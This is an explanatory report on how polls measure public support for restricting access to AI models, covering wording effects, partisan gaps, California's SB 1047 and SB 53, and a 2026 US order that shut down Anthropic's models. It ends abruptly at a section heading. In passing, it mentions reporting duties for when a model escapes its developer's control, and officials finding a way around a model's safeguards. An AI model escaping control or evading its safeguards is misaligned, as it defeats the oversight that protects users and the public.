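# Public reaction to restrictions on access to AI models, and its effect on legislation

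## What counts as restricting access to an AI model

An AI model is a trained computer program that answers questions, writes text and code, or carries out tasks for its user. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose ones, known as frontier models. Most people reach these models through a website, an app or a paid connection to the company's computers, so the company can easily switch a model off or turn a customer away, and a government with power over the company can order it to do either. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the trained parameters, so anyone with a suitable computer can run or alter a copy, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

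An access restriction is a rule or order that limits who may release, obtain or use an AI model. This report covers how voters and online communities react to such limits, and how much of the reaction measured in polls comes from the wording of the question or the party behind the policy. It also covers whether the next AI safety law becomes harder or easier to pass when people come to see a restriction as excessive.

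### From disclosure to a ban

Some AI laws don't restrict access to models. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires disclosure instead. Its text, in the AI law archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and, by the day they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone is hurt, the developer must tell a state office within 15 days. The law doesn't let officials block a release. Its closest thing to a limit on release is the requirement that these developers follow their own frameworks.

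Required testing goes a step further. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities could do harm across the whole European market. Their providers must evaluate them by standard methods, attack them to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks they find. Testing takes time and money, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. It also matters whether the law requires the testing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. That accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without breaking the law.

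Under pre-release approval, also called licensing, a government body must approve a model before it is released to the public. China comes closest in practice, though its written rules do not make this obvious. The 2023 regulations, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), tell providers of public chatbots to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing in 2024. They said the regulator tries out the model using test accounts and sends the company back to retrain it, sometimes for several rounds, until the answers are acceptable. By August 2024, 190 models had passed. The government does not publish failures, so outsiders cannot calculate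 a pass rate. Of two leading scholars of the system, Angela Huyue Zhang considers it registration, while Matt Sheehan considers it closer to licensing. The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots.

A developer can also release a model to selected users only. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that a group of large technology and security firms would use its unreleased Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic has continued this practice, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a product open only to vetted security teams and life scientists. The public can use the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or weaken it in risky fields, so the company is restricting certain abilities more than the model itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, traces the idea of limited release to 2019,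 when OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in stages to give people time to study the effects.

Some restrictions exclude people by nationality. One prominent example is the US order of June 12, 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and led the company to switch both off for everyone. Other restrictions exclude people by age. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025. China's 2023 measures are not an age limit, because they require providers to prevent addiction among minors but still allow minors to use the services.

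Limits on open-weight models have to apply before publication, because afterwards there is no service to suspend. According to the chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), the EU's AI Act exempts free open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from the testing and security duties for systemic-risk models. A developer may therefore publish the weights of a very powerful model but must test it. A stricter rule would forbid publishing models above some level of capability.

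The strictest restrictions are bans and pauses. China's measures let the authorities block foreign AI services that break the rules and suspend domestic providers in serious cases. In the United States, a proposed bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A pause can also apply to models that do not exist yet. A draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal center hold companies to a set pace of capability growth (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

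This ranking by severity is rough. A one-day shutdown may harm users less than a year of slow approvals, and the June order formally excluded only foreigners but worked as a ban.

### Who can impose a restriction

A company can impose nearly all of these restrictions on its own products without anyone's permission, but it cannot impose them on its competitors. It can choose its customers, set a minimum age, leave a country, keep its weights secret or retire a model.

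A president or regulator can bind the whole industry, but in the United States only with powers that Congress has already granted. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, stayed well within those powers. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them, and it expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

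Ten days later the administration used an older power, the export-control order, which stops a company from supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners without a license. American rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The government did not publish its order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) judged that it most likely rested on the export-control statute of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a license for activity that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips bound for China, but had never applied one to every foreign national in the world.

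The two June measures left the American position unclear. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the voluntary scheme became compulsory in practice because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Its best evidence is that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed. The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but the sequence of events is undisputed. How far OpenAI acted out of fear rather than ordinary cooperation remains open.

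A legislature can impose any of these restrictions by statute, within constitutional limits. The practical difference is that a statute is public. RUSI contrasts Europe's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model, with the American order, whose threshold is classified.

### What a bill must pass through

A federal bill needs a sponsor and then, normally, the approval of a committee, where most bills die. The full House and the full Senate must then pass the same text. In the Senate, opponents can usually prolong debate unless 60 of the 100 members vote to end it. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and only a two-thirds vote in both chambers overrides a veto. Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends (the present one ends in January 2027) and must be reintroduced. Clearing committee is therefore a weaker sign that a bill will become law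 than headlines suggest. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

State bills follow much the same path, with a governor in place of the president. A governor vetoes a bill by refusing to sign it after the legislature has passed it. Lawmakers can override the veto, usually with a two-thirds vote, but seldom do.

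Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A federal AI law can therefore loosen restrictions overall if it replaces strict state rules with weaker national ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a preemption proposal from a Republican and a Democrat in the House. But by December, Hashim and colleagues noted that none of the three main frontier-model bills would displace stronger state laws.

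### How to read a poll

Much of the evidence on public reaction comes from polls, which are hard to interpret without knowing who answered. Some pollsters survey all adults, while others survey only likely voters, whom they identify by past voting and stated intentions. Polls of all adults are a better guide to public opinion, but polls of likely voters better show what legislators have to worry about. Non-voters tend to be younger, so the choice can matter for a subject like chatbots.

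A poll's accuracy also depends on how the pollster found these people. A probability-based panel is recruited from a random draw of addresses or telephone numbers, while an opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered online, often for a reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* tested three of each in 2021 on nearly 30,000 American adults, comparing their answers with official figures on 28 subjects such as voting and health. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

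Part of the reason is that some people in opt-in samples click through without reading. Pew calls them bogus respondents. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered "yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, against 1% or 2% in the probability panels. Anyone who always says yes will also support whatever AI rule the pollster describes. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a notorious opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth, a result that was almost certainly wrong. Opt-in polls did come closer than the probability panels on voter turnout, since people who join a probability panel are unusually interested in politics. Pew could check only factual answers, and no official tally exists for opinions about AI, so the size of the error there is unknown.

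The margin of error measures only the chance variation in a random sample. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where 1.96 is the multiplier that covers 95% of possible samples. With 1,000 people and half of them in favor, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 points either way. A poll of that size showing 52% support is therefore consistent with a true figure anywhere from 49% to 55%. The true figure may well fall outside that range, because the formula ignores other sources of error, such as people the pollster could never have reached. Hot Air's *When you hear the margin of error is plus or minus three* (2016) advises readers to think of seven points instead.

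Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. People have little reason to say no when asked simply whether they support safety tests for AI. A forced-choice question introduces a trade-off by making them pick between two policies, such as government approval before release, or free release with companies liable for any harm. But the pollster writes both options and can make one sound foolish. A split-sample experiment checks for this by giving random halves of the sample different wordings. If chance cannot explain a gap between their answers, the wording must have caused it. With 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points, so a 4-point difference is not evidence that the wording mattered.

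Offering "not sure" as an answer in a poll can remove a majority without anyone changing their opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule wins by 62% to 38% when people must take a side, and by 45% to 25% when 30% choose "not sure". The lead shrinks only from 24 points to 20, but the rule no longer has majority support. Both versions are honest. The second shows how many people had no settled view, and an event or a politician can presumably sway those people most easily.

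### Perceived overreach and political viability

Perceived overreach is the belief that a restriction goes further than its purpose justifies, or further than whoever imposed it had the right to go. Pollsters can measure the two parts separately by asking whether a rule goes too far, does not go far enough or is about right, and whether the president or agency should be able to impose it at all. The belief also appears in the reasons people give in comments, speeches and lawsuits. Annoyance alone does not count, because a programmer can be furious about losing a useful tool and still think the government was within its rights.

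Critics of the June order objected to both its proportionality and its legal authority. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had forced the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users after finding one narrow way around the model's safeguards. The Center for American Progress objected that Congress had never voted for such control over releases. Neither can stand in for the public, since Anthropic had a product to defend and the think tank had a political opponent to attack. Their responses do show that someone can want a law because they regard a restriction as overreach. Anthropic wrote that the state should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open statutory process, and the think tank asked Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

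Political viability is how far a later bill gets and which of its obligations survive. Sponsors and their parties, votes and signatures are on record, but finding out which obligations survived requires comparing the texts. California shows why both are necessary. Its legislature passed a frontier-model bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53 became law a year later, but an analysis for the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main tool. Measured by its obligations, SB 53 was only a partial success. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model, but in early December 2026 it was a discussion draft from three House members, one of them a Republican.

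## How the wording of a poll changes support for restrictions

Legislators can find polls showing either strong or weak voter support for limits on AI. In 2024, polls put support for the same California bill at 80% and at 28%. In June 2026, a single survey found 63% support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI, but 21% when it offered a different alternative. Headlines usually leave out the details that produce such gaps, such as the other options offered and whether people could answer "not sure".

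### One ban, two alternatives

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, is based on the June survey. The institute also campaigns for regulation, and Time described it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, just before the US government's order to Anthropic, with a reported margin of error of 4.2 points. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, the kind that Pew found less accurate. In 2023 the institute had the pollster YouGov repeat some of its questions, and it reports that the answers were close. But YouGov also recruits volunteers online, so the comparison could not reveal an error common to all such panels.

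The main questions compared three policies in pairs. Under "no regulation", only users would be responsible for illegal acts involving a model, and its producer would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures against bioweapons and loss of human control. Under "ban", building anything more powerful than today's systems would be illegal until research proved it safe.

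Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban was therefore 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered, so a campaigner for a ban could truthfully cite the first figure and an AI company the second.

The two figures also show how soft the ban's support was. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a smaller sample size for any question that only some people answered. It gives none for these three, so apparently everyone answered them all. If so, at least 42% of the sample (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. That is two-thirds of those who chose the ban in the first case. The institute sensibly concludes that they were mostly rejecting the unregulated option.

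Other polls also suggest that many people choose a middle option when they are offered one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had publicly called for a pause in AI training in 2023, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. That is close to the 63% who preferred a ban to nothing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four paces of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

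The AI Policy Institute says in its report that the survey's three central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but their printed wording contains no argument against guardrails. It lists the dangers that guardrails would address and leaves out any delay, expense or loss of useful features. Guardrails' 70-point lead over "no regulation" is therefore a weak test of public support.

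Other questions in the survey were fairer. The institute counts eight wordings that pit federal oversight against something lighter, and support runs from 59% to 78%:

| What the question asked | For oversight | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
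| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Support does not fall as the measure gets stricter. A bill that would make tests compulsory got 12 points more support than the least popular item, which describes testing that the government was already doing by agreement with companies. Both questions included the objections that government would gain too much influence or control and that innovation would slow. One difference is that the bill would require companies to run the tests, while the other item has government experts run them. This is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the institute did not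 vary that detail on its own. Other polls also show distrust of government as the examiner.

The survey's highest levels of support came from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. Some 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Another 84% agreed with a statement that combined a claim of a "serious risk of losing control" of AI with a call for Congress to address it, so anyone who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no good answer. Questions in this format also draw agreement from people who tend to agree with any statement. The results help show that few voters object in principle, but they are nearly useless for predicting how voters would react to an actual shutdown.

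### The data-center questions

The institute's cleanest example is a pair of questions about banning data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models and which many towns don't want. Refusing to host a data center is not an access restriction, but the institute described the ban in identical words both times, so the change in support comes from the alternative offered (or perhaps from the order of the questions).

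When respondents chose between allowing no new data centers and accepting a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data center. When the data center's AI systems would be subject to guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data center. Support for the ban fell from 49% to 29% among Republicans and from 63% to 44% among Democrats.

The 19-point drop can't be attributed to safety rules alone, because the guardrails in this question also covered transparency and job protections such as retraining, which gave someone worried only about employment a reason to switch. The regulated center also fell short of majority support. The institute reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but those figures come from a third pairing, in which respondents chose between a center with guardrails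 and one with no rules. When they could refuse a center altogether, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans accepted one with guardrails. The institute quotes the higher figures without the alternative respondents were given, although its own results show that support depends on that alternative.

The data-center result is more useful to a legislator than the larger majorities because it suggests that some people who back a ban would accept a rule instead if they believed it would be enforced. It also suggests that by offering no rules, a legislature may push people who would have accepted them towards a ban.

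### "Not sure" and "if it is found to pose a risk"

A week after that survey, on June 18 and 19, the polling firm Verasight questioned 1,690 adults. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 81% supported a federal power to stop the launch of any AI system "if it is found to pose a risk", and 19% opposed it. The firm's summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), puts support at 80%. This power matters most for access restrictions, and it appears more popular than the milder measures in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

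Much of that lead comes from the answers Verasight offered, which ran from strongly support to strongly oppose, with no "not sure". Comparing its result with polls that did offer "not sure" requires leaving out the undecided and calculating the share of the remaining people who were in favor. For a result of 65% to 22%, that is 65 / (65 + 22), or 75%.

| What the question asked | For | Against | Not sure | For, among those who took a side |
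|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight: government may block a system found to pose a risk | 81% | 19% | not offered | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute: a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| AI Policy Institute: required rather than voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| Verasight: government, not companies, has the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% | 35% | 77% |

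On this measure, Verasight's 81% is near the middle of the polls. The method assumes that undecided people, if pressed, would split the way everyone else did, but they might not, since it is easier to agree with a pollster than to object. Still, polls of the same public can differ by 10 or 15 points depending on whether they offer a "not sure" option. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), an earlier survey from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 76% of adults thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, while 12% said no and 12% were unsure. The 76% is lower than Verasight's figure, though proving safety is also a heavier demand.

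The condition "if it is found to pose a risk" probably raised the figure too, because respondents had to assume that the danger was already established. In a real case, as with the June order, the two sides argue over that finding. The phrase also doesn't specify who makes the finding or how large the risk must be. When Verasight asked the same respondents who should prevail if companies disagree with the government, 49% said the government and more than a third were not sure.

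Verasight did not test a version without the condition, so we don't know exactly how much the condition added to support. It could have, because in the same survey it showed a proposal with the sponsor's name to a random half of the sample and without the name to the other half. The table suggests that the condition matters less than the missing answer option. Among people who took a side, support for blocking was only four to six points higher than support for required review or for giving government the last word.

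### Costs that are not costs

People who support regulation in the abstract may stop supporting it when they hear what they would give up. Pollsters have tried to check this by naming a tradeoff in the question. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026, after a summer of security breaches involving AI agents, and found 86% in favor and 9% against requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% also put safety before the pursuit of innovation.

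Those are large majorities, but the people answering may not see slower development as much of a drawback. In the same week, the polling center AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, the more accurate kind. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. To someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes a second benefit.

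Opponents of strict rules argue that the United States would lose its lead over China. Claims Journal reports that 69% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll agreed that staying ahead of China is important, but notes that the poll doesn't show how people rank that goal against safety. AP-NORC asked respondents to rate several goals separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

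Two polls asked voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of China. Balara's (2025) *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's (2026) *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority wanted stricter rules even if these might give China the lead, and more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. Support for caution therefore seems real, at least while China's lead is hypothetical.

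None of these pollsters asked whether people would support a safety rule that took away something they use themselves, such as a chatbot at work, though a restriction like the June order does take a working tool away from its users. Many people would lose little. In Verasight's survey, 29% of adults used AI tools at least once a day and 24% never did. Younger people use them more and are less supportive of compulsory review. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred it to voluntary review, against 65% of all voters. This may be because younger people have more to lose, though opt-in panels are least reliable for this age group. Verasight, whose question mentions no drawback, found almost no such gap, with 80% of under-30s and 84% of over-65s willing to let government block a risky system.

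### A seven-country experiment

Asking "safety or innovation?" also reveals what the pollster is interested in. A conjoint experiment makes this less obvious by having respondents compare two invented proposals that differ in several features, which a computer assigns at random. If people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason, because the other features vary by chance.

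Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. After reading a short text about benefits and risks, respondents saw nine pairs of proposals for governing AI, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and picked the proposal they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied in whether their purpose was to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

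A feature's appeal score is how often people chose proposals that had it, averaged over all the other features. A feature nobody cared about would score 50%. Proposals aimed at safety scored 12 points higher than proposals aimed at innovation, about 56% to 44%.

The 56% score for safety understates the preference, because in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and the choice could not depend on it. Those pairs contribute 50% to each score. If *p* is the percentage choosing safety over innovation in the other pairs, then 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *p* = 56, and *p* is about 60. Safety therefore beat innovation by roughly 60 to 40, a much smaller margin than the 80 to 20 in the direct questions. The margin is smaller partly because people were also weighing other features of the proposals. The main analysis also includes respondents who failed an attention check, and anyone choosing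 at random pulls the result towards 50%.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, so the American figure is probably higher than 60%. It was modest in India and indistinguishable from chance in China. Who writes the rules mattered much less. Across the seven countries, government proposals scored only about three points above those from firms. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of these choices.

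The experiment provides little evidence about support for bans or licensing, since none of its proposals would have stopped a company from releasing anything. It does show that leading questions are not the only reason people in polls prefer safety.

### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

The longest dispute over poll wording took place in 2024, while California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of advanced models and make developers liable for catastrophic harm. Supporters and opponents both commissioned surveys and sent the results to the press.

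| Who was behind the poll | Who answered | What the question offered or told them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-sponsor of the bill, through the pollster YouGov, September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Two answers, one of them "Reject it", and no "not sure" | 80% for, 20% against |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 California voters | A short description of the bill, then the case for it and the case against | 59% for, 20% against, 22% not sure |
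| AI Policy Institute, August | 1,000 California voters | The bill as then written, amid lobbying by Anthropic for changes | 65% for, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill | California voters | Wording that the two sides developed together | More than 60% for, 2.5 times as many as against |
| Industry opponents, August | California likely voters | Fines on small startups, "state bureaucrats", jobs leaving the state | 28% for, 46% against, 26% neutral |

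The 80% support for SB 1047 comes from YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) discloses that the group co-sponsored the bill and paid for the poll. It also cites an earlier California survey by David Binder Research with a similar result. This is apparently the *California Likely Voter Survey*, in which 77% supported the proposal and 55% supported it strongly.

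The wording in the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) presented opponents' arguments fairly. It included their claims that the bill might create red tape, drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest, and their accusation that supporters were fear mongering. Among respondents who took a side, 75% still favored the bill. Excluding "not sure" answers reduces the 21-point gap between this poll and YouGov's to about five points.

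When critics accused the institute of slanting its questions, it responded by writing new ones with Ball, an opponent of the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports results much like the institute's earlier ones. This is the best evidence from the episode, because a majority still supported the bill after an opponent helped write the questions.

The industry poll described the bill very differently. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, a forum post by sl8 (2024), reproduces the question. The question said the law would require small startups "to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". It then mentioned the loss of investment and jobs, and asked for an opinion "given everything you just read".

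Strictly, a push poll is a mass calling campaign that spreads an attack while pretending to be a survey. This poll looks more like a message test, in which a campaign finds out which arguments would hurt the other side. It is worthless as a measure of what Californians thought of SB 1047, but its results are alarming for supporters of such bills because they suggest what a one-sided campaign might achieve. Only 38% of the people who took a side were in favor, compared with 75% when the institute gave both sides' arguments. Both questions raised much the same fear of companies leaving, so the difference probably arose because this poll mentioned fines on startups and left out the arguments for the bill.

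### What people call overreach

Pollsters seldom ask whether a restriction on AI goes too far. Two surveys from early 2026 came close, each about a somewhat different kind of government power.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), which defends free speech in the United States, polled 1,000 Americans from January 20 to 27. It found 72% at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating human-made expression that uses AI. However, more people were very or extremely concerned about AI use (41%) than about its regulation (35%). The poll also found that 92% thought it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI, but as with the off-switch question, hardly anyone would say no to this.

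In FIRE's poll, about 41% were very or extremely concerned that officials could use laws on AI-generated content to suppress criticism of politicians, but nearly half had little or no concern about the effect on comedians' parodies. People seem to object more to the motive they suspect than to the restriction itself. However, FIRE asked about what people may say with AI, so the results don't transfer directly to a rule on which models a company may release.

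The other poll concerned the Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to penalize Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports a survey of 1,976 adults that the polling firm Morning Consult conducted for ITIF on February 25. In it, 47% called penalizing Anthropic government overreach, 29% called it necessary for national security, and about a quarter held neither view.

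Of these respondents, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Among those who knew of it, 50% chose "overreach" and 35% chose "necessary". They were more likely than respondents overall to have an opinion, but they leaned much the same way. Among people who took a side, 59% of the informed group chose "overreach", compared with 62% of all respondents.

Here the company imposed the limits and the government wanted them lifted, so respondents who sided with Anthropic were defending a restriction. This makes their answers easier to reconcile with Verasight's finding four months later that 49% would give government the final say in safety disputes and 15% would give it to companies, because a person can hold both views by favoring whichever side is more careful. The wording may also explain the difference, since "penalizing" a company sounds harsher than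 having "the final say". The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because no pollster asked the same people about both situations in matching words. If the first explanation is right, a shutdown order would provoke less anger over government power than the ITIF figures suggest, as long as people believed the danger was real.

### What survives a change of wording

Whenever a pollster presented both sides or mentioned a drawback, more people chose caution than speed. The one clear reversal was in the industry poll on SB 1047, which presented only the case against the bill. Most people who have an opinion also want some compulsory check on the most powerful models before release. The size of that majority varies with the wording of the question, so anyone who quotes it without the question should expect an opponent to cite a different number.

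Support for stopping development outright does not survive. It drops below a third as soon as people can choose something milder.

Support for putting government in charge is also weaker than some polls suggest. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But when Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in May to rate government and industry separately, 54% gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for the issue, slightly more than the 51% who gave it to the federal government. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety, but only 54% thought the government should write them, while 72% wanted independent experts to do the testing. Support reached 74% of voters when the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll described the regulator as a bipartisan government agency, according to MediaPost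 (2026). The word "bipartisan" may have helped by easing the worry that one party will abuse the power.

Concern about AI may not have much effect on how people vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. Half of the respondents said AI was moving too fast. But when asked which of 13 issues they cared about, respondents overall ranked AI last, although the poll's sponsor had good reason to hope it would rank higher.

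## Party labels and the risk of a partisan split

Few voters rank AI high among their concerns, so many have never needed a firm view on how to regulate it. These voters often adopt their party's view, relying on party cues, which are information about which party or politician backs a policy. A voter who has never thought about licensing AI models, but hears that her party's leaders favor it, can guess that she would too. Hearing that the other party's leaders favor it may turn her against it. As long as leaders on both sides say similar things, or nothing, voters have no cue to follow.

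In two survey experiments, one on drilling and one on immigration, *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* found that polarization among party leaders strengthened the effect of party endorsements on people's opinions and weakened the effect of substantive information. Polarization also made people more confident in their less informed opinions. If AI became similarly polarized, evidence that a model was dangerous would influence voters less than the party of whoever wanted to restrict it.

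### How far apart the parties are

The size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Majorities of both parties chose "too little", but Democrats did so far more often. In June, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found almost no gap on blocking risky systems, while the AI Policy Institute found gaps in both directions.

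| What people supported or said | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| AI Policy Institute: a ban on more powerful AI rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% | +17 |
| AI Policy Institute: formal review, as for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| AI Policy Institute: required rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% | +8 |
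| Verasight: government may block a system found to pose a risk | 83% | 80% | +3 |
| AI Policy Institute: a bill requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| AI Policy Institute: the testing that the government already does with companies | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| AI Policy Institute: limits on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | 61% | 72% | −11 |

The institute's sample included only about 350 people from each party. The margin of error on the gap between two groups is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), or about 7 points here. Weighting a sample to resemble the electorate makes estimates less precise, and the institute's reported margin for the whole survey implies that the margin on the gap is nearer 10 points. The 8- and 9-point gaps it found between the parties could therefore be due to chance.

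Among the larger gaps, Democrats were more willing to halt development, while Republicans were more willing to keep American technology from foreign rivals. Both policies restrict access, so which party favors a restriction more may depend on whom it shuts out. The parties also differ on cooperation with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. The gap was narrower, 55% against 49%, on the AI Policy Institute's question about shared safety standards, which mentioned allies and compared the standards to those for aviation.

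Annenberg's 24-point gap is the largest in the table, but people answering its question were partly judging the party in power. A Republican who wants strict rules may still hesitate to say that a Republican administration has done too little. The institute's results suggest the same effect. Democrats were 8 points more supportive than Republicans of required review in general, but 9 points less supportive of the testing that the Trump administration was already doing.

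Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight issues better or worse than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy. In each party, 22% said Harris would have done about the same on AI, against 6% or 7% on immigration. AI looks less partisan than the other issues by this measure, but most Democrats already assumed that their own candidate would handle it better, though the parties had no settled positions on it. Many people may therefore be ready to follow their party's lead once it takes a position.

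### An experiment with Bernie Sanders's name

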